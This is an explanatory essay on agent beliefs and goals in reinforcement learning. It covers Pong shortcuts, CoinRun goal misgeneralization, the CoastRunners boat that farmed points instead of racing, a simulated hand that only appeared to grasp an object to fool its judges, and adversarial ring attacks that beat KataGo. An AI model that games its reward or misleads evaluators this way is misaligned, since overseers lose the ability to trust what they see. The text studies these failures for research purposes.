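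Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent won more than 95% of its games, often with a "kill shot" that the built-in opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, they thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. But their saliency maps suggested that as the ball approached, almost nothing mattered to the agent's choices except its own paddle, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that reliably beat this one predictable opponent. *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019) describes a fully trained agent that also scored with the same shot in nearly every round, then retreated to the lower right corner. A weaker, half-trained agent looked more like it was acting on a belief about the ball, because it followed the ball at every step, though it seemed to lose some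 rounds as a result.

The importance maps of Delfosse and colleagues seemed more reassuring because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, where a sensible human player would look. Yet the same agents couldn't return the ball once the opponent was hidden. An importance map shows that an object affects the choice of action, but not what the agent uses the object for. These agents apparently used the opponent's paddle to position their own, while a sensible player might use it to decide where to aim.

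Importance maps are better at exposing a cue located where no sensible player would look. Greydanus and colleagues showed this by adding pixels at the top of the screen that gave away an expert's next move. The maps helped even non-experts recognize agents that relied on these hints. Reliance on the opponent's paddle is much harder to detect this way, because the paddle is a normal part of the game.

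A dark patch on a saliency map can also be misleading. Greydanus and colleagues blurred only the current frame, but their agent had a memory and could have worked out the ball's path from earlier frames. Blurring the ball would then have had little effect, so the map would show the ball as dark even if the agent was using it to position the paddle.

### Making the games easier

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, including Delfosse, looked for similar failures in many games. Earlier studies had often tested trained agents on harder versions of games, where a drop in score might only mean the game had become too difficult. This team mostly made the games easier, or changed them in ways that shouldn't matter to a player who understood them. They released the altered games as a collection called HackAtari.

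The original code of the Atari games isn't public, so the researchers changed the numbers in the console's memory during play. To make the Pong opponent stand still, they found the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever its value showed that the ball was moving toward the agent, they overwrote the opponent's vertical position with its previous value. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped the cars. In other games they changed only colors.

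They tested agents on 17 games with 32 alterations in all. The agents had trained only on the original games, in most cases for 200 million frames, and did not learn further during the tests. Six of the training methods used ordinary screen images. Four of these (DQN and its relatives MDQN, i-DQN and C51) estimate the reward that will follow each action. PPO adjusts the policy directly, and IMPALA uses a more complex network and collects experience from many copies of a game at once. The average scores in Pong were as follows.

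| Player | Normal Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| Human novices | −15.2 | −12.2 |

Performance also dropped in other games. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learned from ordinary images, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games used to compare agents with people. When the cars in Freeway were stopped, DQN, C51 and i-DQN all went from about 30 successful crossings to none, although IMPALA did slightly better than before.

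For the human comparison, the researchers recruited people online and gave each of them one game. The players practiced for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the altered version for another 15. The main text gives the number of players as 128 in one place and 134 in another. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions for reasons such as technical trouble or stopping play, so the results come from 128 players. They improved on 13 of the 15 games, in most cases by a lot, but did slightly worse on Bank Heist and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed.

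The paper's title should be read with some care where Pong is concerned. The human novices lost heavily in both versions, and with the opponent standing still they scored only about three points more than the DQN and PPO agents that had supposedly collapsed. The study compares changes in performance, not levels. It subtracts the score of random play, about −20.6 in both versions, and takes the change as a share of the original margin. PPO's margin over random play fell from 38.6 points to 5.6, a loss of 85%. The human margin rose from 5.4 to 8.4, so a gain of three points counts as 55%. The uncertainty ranges of the two human scores also overlap widely. The claim that people cope with these changes rests mainly on other games, such as Freeway, where their average doubled from 18 crossings to 36.

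### Could the strange pictures be to blame?

An agent that follows the ball might also fail the test. It would have learned from screens that always showed an opponent roughly level with the ball. A screen with the opponent missing or in the wrong place might produce network activity unlike any in training, and the agent might then choose useless actions. If this is likely, the failures are weak evidence that an agent follows the paddle rather than the ball.

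Results from other games show that the worry is realistic. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of blocks. When Blüml, Tatai and colleagues colored the paddle and ball red, PPO's score dropped from 391 to 4, even though the rules and the ball's motion were unchanged. Coloring the blocks red instead did no harm. In Boxing, coloring the player red reduced PPO's score from 99 to −1. These agents relied on color or brightness in some way, so their policies are shortcuts in Geirhos and colleagues' sense. But it doesn't follow that they had no representation of the ball or the boxer during training. They may have identified these objects by color and tracked them accurately until the color changed.

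Making a game easier doesn't remove this problem, because an easier game can differ from what a network saw in training as much as a harder one can. It does rule out the explanation that the altered game was too hard, and agents that train on the altered Pong games from the start do as well as agents in the normal game.

The human comparison helps somewhat more, because it shows that a player who has learned the original game can cope with the change. But the human players had a lifetime's experience of moving objects in changing colors and lighting. They also read a description of the game and its objective, whereas the agents had only the score. A sample instruction page for Freeway even mentions that all the cars have stopped. People always played the altered version last, when they had had the most practice, and they could keep learning during the last 15 minutes, while the agents' policies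 were frozen. So the human results show that the altered games are manageable for someone with this background, but they can't show why a particular network failed.

In some games, an agent may also fail because it was pursuing a different goal from the intended one. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb up and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the ground floor earns more points, and agents tend to learn to do that instead. The HackAtari version removes the monkeys and the falling coconuts, leaving a safe path to the joey. In that version, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to zero. An agent that aimed to punch monkeys would have nothing left to do even if it represented the screen accurately, so this result is poor evidence about the agent's beliefs.

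### Agents that lost less

Better evidence comes from agents trained on the same game with the same method but different inputs. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, used PPO to train Pong agents on six kinds of input. One was the ordinary screen image. Four blacked out the background and kept the moving objects, either as originally drawn or as plain boxes. The last replaced the image with a list of numbers, including each object's position and size.

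| What the agent received | Normal Pong | Opponent stands still | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 21 | −4.4 | not given |
| Objects as drawn, no background | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Identical plain boxes | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Boxes shaded by kind of object | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| A separate layer for each kind | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| List of numbers | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

All six agents played the normal game perfectly and differed only in the altered games. The opponent's paddle had always been level with the ball before, so a motionless opponent was new to every agent. The agent that saw the objects as drawn still lost only one point, so an unfamiliar scene was not enough to make an agent fail. The agent that received a list of numbers lost every point. Its inputs were in an unfamiliar combination, but an odd-looking image could not have caused its failure, because it saw no image.

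The agents that saw boxes played perfectly when the opponent was missing but less well when it stood still. If unfamiliarity were the whole problem, removing the opponent should have hurt their play at least as much as keeping it still. If the agents relied partly on the opponent's paddle, a paddle in the wrong place would mislead them in a way that a missing one could not. The second explanation fits better, although scores against the still opponent varied a lot, ranging from −2 to 20 with plain boxes, for example.

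It is less clear why removing the background should lead networks to rely on the ball, since the opponent's paddle was still there. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues suggest that networks learn to rely on whichever feature is easiest to extract. The networks that received pictures also process neighboring parts of the image together, and the ball touches the agent's own paddle when it bounces. Removing the clutter may have made that bounce easier to pick up than the opponent's paddle, which is farther away. This fits what Neuwirth and Riley found when they enlarged the ball. The benefit did not extend to every game. In Freeway, agents with simplified images still did much worse when the traffic behaved differently.

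IMPALA also learned Pong from ordinary images, but it lost only three points when the opponent stood still, so a motionless opponent doesn't make the image too unfamiliar for every network that learns from the screen. IMPALA was already a weaker player than most of the other agents. Its network and training method both differ from theirs, so the comparison doesn't show which difference made it depend less on the opponent.

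The failing agents may still have had some information about the ball. The ordinary-image agent in the table above scored −4.4 with the opponent standing still, far better than random play. *Does DQN really learn?* (He, Rammohan and colleagues, 2022) used a probe, a simple model trained to extract a given piece of information from a network's activity, to predict where the ball would land on a DQN agent's side. The probe accounted for 41% of the variation in landing height for the standard agent, and 55% and 57% for agents trained against earlier versions of themselves. The self-trained agents also beat the standard one by around 20 points. But in games where the opponent follows the ball, a probe could get much of this information from the opponent's height. Even if the information came from the ball itself, that wouldn't show that the policy used it. Testing that would require causal interventions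 on the network's activity.

A more direct test would check whether the agent moves toward the height at which the opponent stopped. The tables give only the final scores, not where the agent moved. Dillies and colleagues do show one example in which, with the opponent hidden, an agent moves down and misses a ball it would have caught in the normal game. A systematic record of such errors would be more useful than many more scores.

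The evidence for the paddle shortcut is therefore strongest for the SCoBots, because their decision trees can be read. It is good but indirect for ordinary networks, and weaker still for the other HackAtari games, where a drop in score doesn't identify the cue. All of these players are small networks that learned a single game from scratch. The general models of 2026 have learned from vast amounts of text and images, much as the human players brought their experience of the world to the study, so these scores can't be used to predict how such a model would cope with a hidden opponent.

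Delfosse and colleagues call the Pong failure a case of goal misalignment and compare it to that of an agent in another game, CoinRun, which ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin. But the Pong agent may have been trying to return the ball and using the wrong evidence to locate it, or it may have been trying only to stay level with the other paddle. Both explanations predict wins in the normal game and misses when the opponent stands still. To tell a mistaken cue from a mistaken goal, researchers need a case where the agent keeps its skills and visibly uses them to get something else.

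## A coin collector and a boat racer that pursue the wrong thing

When researchers changed the video game CoinRun, agents kept their skills but used them to go somewhere other than the coin they had been rewarded for reaching.

### Running past the coin

A CoinRun agent starts at the left of a level and has to jump over lava and dodge saws and moving enemies to reach a coin. Only the coin earns points, and it is worth 10. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels, but always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The agents became good at finishing levels, and an onlooker would have said that the agents saw the coin and were going to get it.

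The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

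Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 new levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but anything that keeps running right will often bump into the coin. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The researchers think the trained agent's extra 3.63 percentage points may come just from its skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

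Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, an agent that ignores the coin and hits it only by accident. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline, so the coin may have attracted it slightly.

"Get to the end" is only a guess at the agent's goal. The agent might have been heading for the wall that the coin always lay beside. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went straight through and kept going right. The same network also estimates the reward still to come. This estimate guides training but does not choose actions. It was highest just before the wall, so anyone who inferred the agent's goal from it would have been wrong.

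Langosco and colleagues propose a test for whether an agent is pursuing a goal or merely reacting. It compares how probable the agent's path is under two broad hypotheses. Under the first, the agent is trying to reach some goal from a list of possible goals. Under the second, it follows a fixed rule that turns whatever it observes into a movement. If the first hypothesis makes the path more probable and the agent still earns little reward, it has misgeneralized its goal. They tried the test in a simple grid world on routes they had constructed themselves. It gave a 99.99% probability that a route to the goal's former location was goal-directed, compared with about 7% for a random walk that followed a memorized path only if it happened to meet one. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in complex environments, so they judged the CoinRun agent by watching what it did.

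### A few moved coins in training

Developers can easily reduce this failure if they know to look for it. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents missed the coin much less often in the test, and more randomization helped further. A replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that agents trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect them anywhere.

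So the original agents could probably have learned what a coin looks like, but their training didn't require it, since going right earned every coin and was presumably easier to learn. How much variation an agent needs depends on the task, though. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Letting the cheese appear in a larger region during training helped, but the mouse still used location as a guide until the region was quite large.

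Designers usually won't know in advance which wrong goal to guard against. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) favors training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. Designers don't need to identify the wrong goal to use this method, because these tend to be levels where pursuing it leads to different behavior than pursuing the intended goal. But such levels must be available during training, and their rewards must be correct.

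### The boat and the hand

In CoinRun the reward was right and the training levels were too uniform. Two older cases had a fault in the evaluator itself.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

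A viewer who saw only the boat might have said that the agent was lost or thought the lagoon was part of the course, but after seeing the score would more likely have said that it knew exactly when the targets would come back. That knowledge would better explain the agent's success, but the timing alone doesn't establish it. Training could have strengthened a circle of the right length without the agent representing the delay before the targets reappear. Changing the delay would help to decide between these explanations, because an agent with a fixed circle would keep arriving at the old times until further training corrected it.

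The following year OpenAI and DeepMind tried to avoid hand-written rewards. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watches two short clips of the agent's behavior and picks the one closer to the goal. The system finds the reward function that best explains these choices and trains the agent on it. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. But the reward measured what looked right to the judges. A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it.

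A judge who approved the clip would have said that the agent knew where the object was and had taken hold of it. The judge's false belief doesn't show that the agent had any belief about the judge or the camera. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) distinguishes levels of deception. A stick insect's body misleads predators without the insect doing anything. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may simply have learned that whining gets it outside. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. The hand's movement could easily be like the dog's whine, since the judges only had to prefer clips in which the hand happened to cover the object. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to help the judges estimate depth.

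### When two reward functions disagree

In both cases there are two reward functions, one for what the designers wanted and a proxy that the agent actually trained on. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this into a definition. Write *J*₁(A) for the total reward that policy A can expect under the first function, and *J*₂(A) for its total under the second. The two functions are hackable if there are policies A and B for which

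*J*₁(A) < *J*₁(B) and *J*₂(A) > *J*₂(B).

Switching from A to B then raises one reward and lowers the other. For the boat, let A be ordinary human racing and B be circling the lagoon. If we set the average human score at 100, the switch raises the proxy reward from 100 to 120. If finishing the race is worth 1 and not finishing is worth 0, the switch lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.

Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show that a safe proxy is hard to write. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the proxy leaves something out.

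| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy that counts attic and bedroom | Proxy that counts only the attic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If the proxy counts only the attic, a robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic gains a point on the proxy and loses one on the true reward, so this pair is hackable. The proxy that counts two rooms is safe as long as the robot follows a fixed plan. Any gain on that proxy means at least one more counted room is clean, and the robot can lose at most the kitchen in exchange, which is worth no more than the room gained.

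That safety disappears if the robot may choose at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic on 40% of days. It averages 0.4 on the two-room proxy and 1.4 on the true reward. If it stops cleaning the kitchen and cleans the attic on 50% of days, the proxy rises to 0.5 and the true reward falls to 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all policies are allowed, including random ones, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same total.

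Their definition therefore covers almost every proxy anyone would use, and meeting it means only that optimizing the proxy *could* make things worse. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical standard. It uses a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. A policy optimized for the proxy is reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy. The boat meets this standard too, if the base policy is human racing.

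The CoinRun agent did not hack its reward in either sense. As Langosco and colleagues point out, an agent that exploits a faulty reward scores well by that reward, while an agent that misgeneralizes its goal scores badly in the new situation.

### Unseen or unwanted

The coin agent is easy to describe as having the goal of going right rather than getting coins, but at least three accounts of what it believes predict that it will run past the coin. It may not represent the coin at all. It may register the coin but be indifferent to it. Or it may have the intended goal but fail to recognize a coin away from the wall, so that it runs right because that is where coins have always been.

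An action is evidence of a belief only if we assume a desire, so the inference depends on how well we know the desire. We can reasonably guess that an animal wants food, safety or a mate. But Smith and colleagues point out that we are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals, so we have to infer both from the action alone.

Conclusions about a game-playing agent's beliefs depend on the goal we assume it has. Hershberger could assume that a chick wanted to reach the cup after a night without food, so its running the wrong way was evidence of what it understood. If we assume that the CoinRun agent wants the coin, its behavior shows that it is badly mistaken about where the coin is, but if we assume that it wants to go right, the same behavior shows no mistake and is no evidence of what it believes about the coin. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026)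 notes that formal work on inferring an agent's model of its environment from its competence has a similar gap, because it takes the agent's goal as given. But training in an environment that fits two goals equally well can produce an agent with the wrong one.

It may not always be possible to pin down a belief completely. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who says a lost keycard is at home. There may be no further fact about whether this person believes it is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or on some flat surface. Likewise, there may be no fact about whether a network represents "the coin" or "the yellow thing by the wall" if the two were always the same object in training. This limits how finely one can describe a belief, but researchers can still learn a lot about whether the network registers a moved coin at all.

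One way to identify an agent's goal is to give it choices. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach one object, or one object and then another, and afterwards offered them pairs of objects, including shapes and colors they had not seen in training. Although training had not rewarded any particular choice between two objects, a single score for each object correctly predicted, for 89.73% of held-out pairs, which one the agent would reach more often. Goals from the first stage of training still influenced agents after the second, so even the latest reward is a poor guide to what an agent pursues.

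These agents tended to follow shape more than color. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in an agent trained on a yellow line, which chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature becomes the goal evidently depends on details of the objects and the training, and is hard to predict without testing.

A choice test can also provide evidence about belief, because an agent that reliably picks one object over another must register some difference between them. In CoinRun, one could offer the agent two equally good routes to the right, with a coin on one of them. If the agent favored that route, it would have to register the coin somehow. If it took each route half the time, we still wouldn't know whether it was indifferent to the coin or unable to detect it.

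### Looking inside the network

*Understanding RL vision* had already examined a network trained on ordinary CoinRun levels and found activity that responded to coins and raised the network's estimate of success. Once, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, set off the same response and briefly raised the estimate from 95% to 98%. Yet this network also runs past a coin placed elsewhere in the level. So an agent can have a coin detector that works during training and still not go after coins, though this detector may work properly only near a wall. Separately, Langosco and colleagues compared 950 images with and without a coin and found that the coin made no discernible difference to their own agent's estimate. That agent may either not detect the coin or detect it and give it no value, and the result fits both explanations equally well.

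The same article tests whether a detector matters to behavior by editing the network's weights by hand to blind it to saws. The share of levels the network lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed. Doing the same to the coin detector would show whether the policy uses it.

The best internal evidence comes from the maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which had been trained with the cheese always somewhere in the top right five-by-five squares. They looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the route to the cheese split off from the route to the top right corner. The agent went to the cheese in 71.4% of them. Distances in the maze partly predicted whether it did. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers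 controlled for the number of steps, which suggests that the agent was drawn to nearby cheese and was not just weighing the length of the route.

One layer of the network produces 128 grids of numbers laid out like the maze, and 11 of them tracked where the cheese was. Mini and colleagues replaced the numbers in these 11 grids with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place, so most of the effect came from the cheese's location. Raising a single number in one grid often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, although it sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

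So an agent can carry information about an object, use it to steer, and still pass the object by in some situations. For this network, a miss isn't proof that the agent failed to detect the cheese. The result doesn't carry over directly to CoinRun, because the cheese moved around a little during training, which made tracking it useful, while the coin never moved relative to the end of the level.

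*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent that has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order and then a gem. From activity in the middle of the network, a probe could tell which of these the agent was pursuing with up to 99.3% accuracy. In a maze without locks, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding the same number to all the activity in one layer made it go for the green key 94% of the time. In this network, at least, changing the target left the agent's ability to navigate intact. According to the thesis, such large shifts push the network into states it would not normally reach, so they may not work the way its ordinary choice of target does.

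Some researchers doubt that a network's goals can be identified by examining the network. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks, and classifiers that could not tell from the networks' weights which task each had learned. It concludes that networks can realize one goal in too many ways for it to have a recognizable signature. This is a good reason not to expect a universal goal detector, but it is a much weaker objection to the work of Mini and colleagues, who studied a single network, moved the cheese, and checked how changing the network's activity affected its behavior.

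Another approach starts from the agent's beliefs. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses probes to decode a language model's map of a grid world, then evaluates the model's moves against that map rather than the real grid. An agent that fails to reach its target may have acted sensibly on a mistaken map. This method still assumes a target, but it can distinguish a false belief from a failure to act on a true one.

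A good test for the coin agent would be to change the agent's goal and measure how quickly it adapts, much as Dickinson changed the value of an outcome to a rat. An agent that already represents the coin should need little new training to start collecting it. Armstrong and colleagues came close to this test. Their method inferred two candidate rewards, one for reaching the end and one for the coin, and had a person choose between them. After another 100,000 steps of training on the coin reward, one two-thousandth of the original amount, their agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. That quick improvement fits an agent that already represented the coin, but a network that represented only walls and enemies might also learn to detect a bright yellow disc quickly. Distinguishing these explanations would require giving the same extra training to an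 agent that had learned the game with the coin invisible, and comparing the two agents.

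## A Go program that beats champions and loses to a simple plan

Several versions of KataGo, a Go program that outplays the best human players, have lost to a plan that an amateur can learn. A shortcut seems less likely to survive in such a strong program than in the Pong and CoinRun agents, which each learned one much simpler game and relied on things that a small change to the game exposed. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one, but only with a two-stone head start. According to Guancha's *Given Two Stones, World's Top-Ranked Korean Player Beats AI* (2026), Go insiders had thought that even one win would be a success, because KataGo had crushed other professionals at the same handicap.

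### Groups, liberties and eyes

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more territory. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) explains the rules for capturing stones. Stones of one color that connect along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. The opponent captures the group by occupying its last liberty.

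An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. A group with two eyes is normally alive, meaning permanently safe from capture, because the opponent would have to fill both eyes, and a stone placed in either one would have no liberties. *A Dynamical Systems Approach for Static Evaluation in Go* (2011) points out that you cannot tell whether stones are alive by looking only at each stone and its neighbors, because the answer can depend on the whole group.

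KataGo combines a neural network with search. The network proposes moves and estimates who will win, and the search uses both to explore possible continuations. KataGo's developers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. The network learned mostly from tens of millions of games against itself.

### The ring

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. KataGo's network stayed fixed while the attacker played against it repeatedly and used that same network to predict KataGo's replies. One early attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too soon. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, so the attacker had to find another way to win.

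The new attacker won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search, a setting in which KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player. KataGo is superhuman at 4,096 visits, but Wang and colleagues report that the attacker still won 97.3% of games. Even at 10 million visits, KataGo lost 72% of the games, although the attacker used only 600 visits.

The attacker first places a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones eventually form a ring. Meanwhile, the attacker surrounds the ring from outside, fills its liberties and captures it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, analyzed one game in which KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189. Wang and colleagues think that someone who had played for only a few months might have found the saving moves. In another game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 91% on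 move 248, below 1% on move 250 and above 99% on move 254, then lost the ring on move 273.

The attacker is not a strong Go player. Tony Wang, a novice on the team, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Pelrine studied its games and used the same plan without computer help during play. *Human games*, the team's record of these matches, lists 14 wins in 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest available on the Go server KGS. In the remaining game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start.

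### How a count can go wrong

KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested a cause in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a post about these results. At the time, KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighboring points. Information about a liberty at one end of a group therefore has to travel stone by stone to the other end. An easy way to count liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone. If a stone receives a count of three from the east and has one liberty of its own, it passes four to the west.

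This works if the group is a line or branches like a tree, because the messages stop at the ends. In a ring, the messages can keep circulating and add the same liberties again on every lap. A ring with five liberties might be counted as having ten or fifteen, and so look safe when it is close to capture. A correct method would have to keep track of which points it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape. Wu guessed that large rings that are not safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, too few to push the network toward the harder method. He was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right.

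However, KataGo receives liberty counts as part of its input, so a simple miscount of liberties is unlikely to fully explain its mistakes. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* gives such built-in features as a reason for studying a similar program, Leela Zero, instead. In a comment on that study, Wu said that the same error seemed to affect eyes, and recommended investigating those first. Overcounting eyes should hurt a program's play more consistently, since groups with two or more eyes are almost always alive whatever surrounds them.

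### Attempts to remove the weakness

In December 2022 Wu began starting about 0.1% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. By May 2023 KataGo beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games without search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new network, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two defenses of their own. For the first defense, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the second, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a kind of network that can directly combine information from distant points on the board. In each row of the table, the attacker plays the program it was trained against.

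| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any defense | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses made KataGo harder to beat, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attacker was quick and easy, but a retrained attacker could find another kind of ring. Wu, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary, listed some of the ways these fights vary, such as the size of the ring, whether it has an eye and how many liberties the groups around it have. Too little of what the network learns carries over from large groups in general to rings, or from one ring to another.

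The transformer's losses are evidence against part of Wu's original explanation. If the problem came only from passing messages between neighbors, the transformer should not have had it, because it isn't restricted in that way. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the root cause. But the transformer had also seen few rings in training, so the shortage of examples remains a good explanation.

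Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that alternates between convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games from the original attacker, the estimated probability of a successful attack was 70.44% for a purely convolutional network and 23.91% for the mixed one. This is encouraging, but KataGo's earlier defenses also worked against the original attacker and failed once the attacker could adapt.

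KataGo's training page announced a much stronger large network in April 2026, and KataGo has since released networks based on transformers. The Go analysis service AI Sensei reports in *Transformers are here* that these misread complicated fights less often. Neither announcement gives results against ring attacks. Stronger ordinary play is a poor guide to resistance to these attacks, so it is not known whether a newly trained attacker could beat the 2026 networks.

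### No belief, or a belief with a blind spot

KataGo may never have represented whether a group was alive, and instead relied on features that usually go with being alive, much as the Pong agents relied on the opponent's paddle. Or it may have represented this but misjudged ring-shaped groups. People make similar mistakes. Two equal lines look unequal if one has arrowheads pointing inward and the other has them pointing outward, but nobody concludes that people can't see length.

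A participant in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* asked Wu how he could know that the network represented the life and death of groups. "Definitely it's not proven!" Wu answered, but he had some evidence. KataGo predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, which shows which groups it treats as alive. Wu edited positions by adding or removing eyes, liberties and connections, and watched how the predictions changed. The large error appeared when a connection closed the ring and went away when he broke the ring, even if the group inside was still surrounded. He had also trained shallower networks in which information could not cross the whole board. These predicted that stones near an eye would survive but gave uncertain predictions for distant stones in the same group, as one would expect if information about eyes spreads outward along the stones.

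Another attack on KataGo exploits Go's "superko" rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position. In this "gift attack," as Tseng and colleagues call it, KataGo gives away two stones in a situation where the rule stops it from recapturing. The attack beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same whichever version of the rule was in force. Bennett requires that beliefs vary with what an animal can sense, so by his standard the network has no belief that the rule matters here. By contrast, its predictions about groups do respond correctly to eyes and connections across a great many positions.

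The argument against KataGo having a representation of life is based on how the network learns. A person who understands liberties can count them around a ring of any shape, including one they have never seen, whereas KataGo needed examples of some rings and then more examples for others. If it had a single general representation of life with one fault, correcting that fault on a few rings should have fixed most of the others. Wu himself describes these networks as learning "heuristics on top of heuristics", and cites positions in which Leela Zero failed to detect that a large group had only one liberty left.

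The blind-spot description still seems closer to the truth, provided that "representation" does not imply a grasp of the definition. Eyes and liberties keep a group on the board, whereas the opponent's paddle in Pong has no bearing on where the ball will land. If Wu is right, KataGo was counting the right things but counting some of them twice. The comparison with visual illusions is imperfect, though. Someone who measures the two lines will keep believing they are equal, even though they still look different. Search gives KataGo a similar check, since more visits make it somewhat harder to beat, but the swings in its estimated chance of winning suggest that the correction doesn't last.

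Studying the network's internals could settle more of this. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on groups with and without a ring, but such a comparison, like an importance map, doesn't show how the network uses the difference. Causal interventions can show more. The Leela Zero study found a few components responsible for how the network evaluated ladders, which are zigzag chases across the board. If someone found the components that represent the eye count, they could lower the count for a ring and see whether KataGo's predictions became correct.

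### Why millions of games did not expose the error

Suppose that dangerous rings turn up in one game in a thousand. A program that misjudged every one of them, and so lost all of those games, would lower its win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. Nobody would notice this in its results, and training would do little to correct it.

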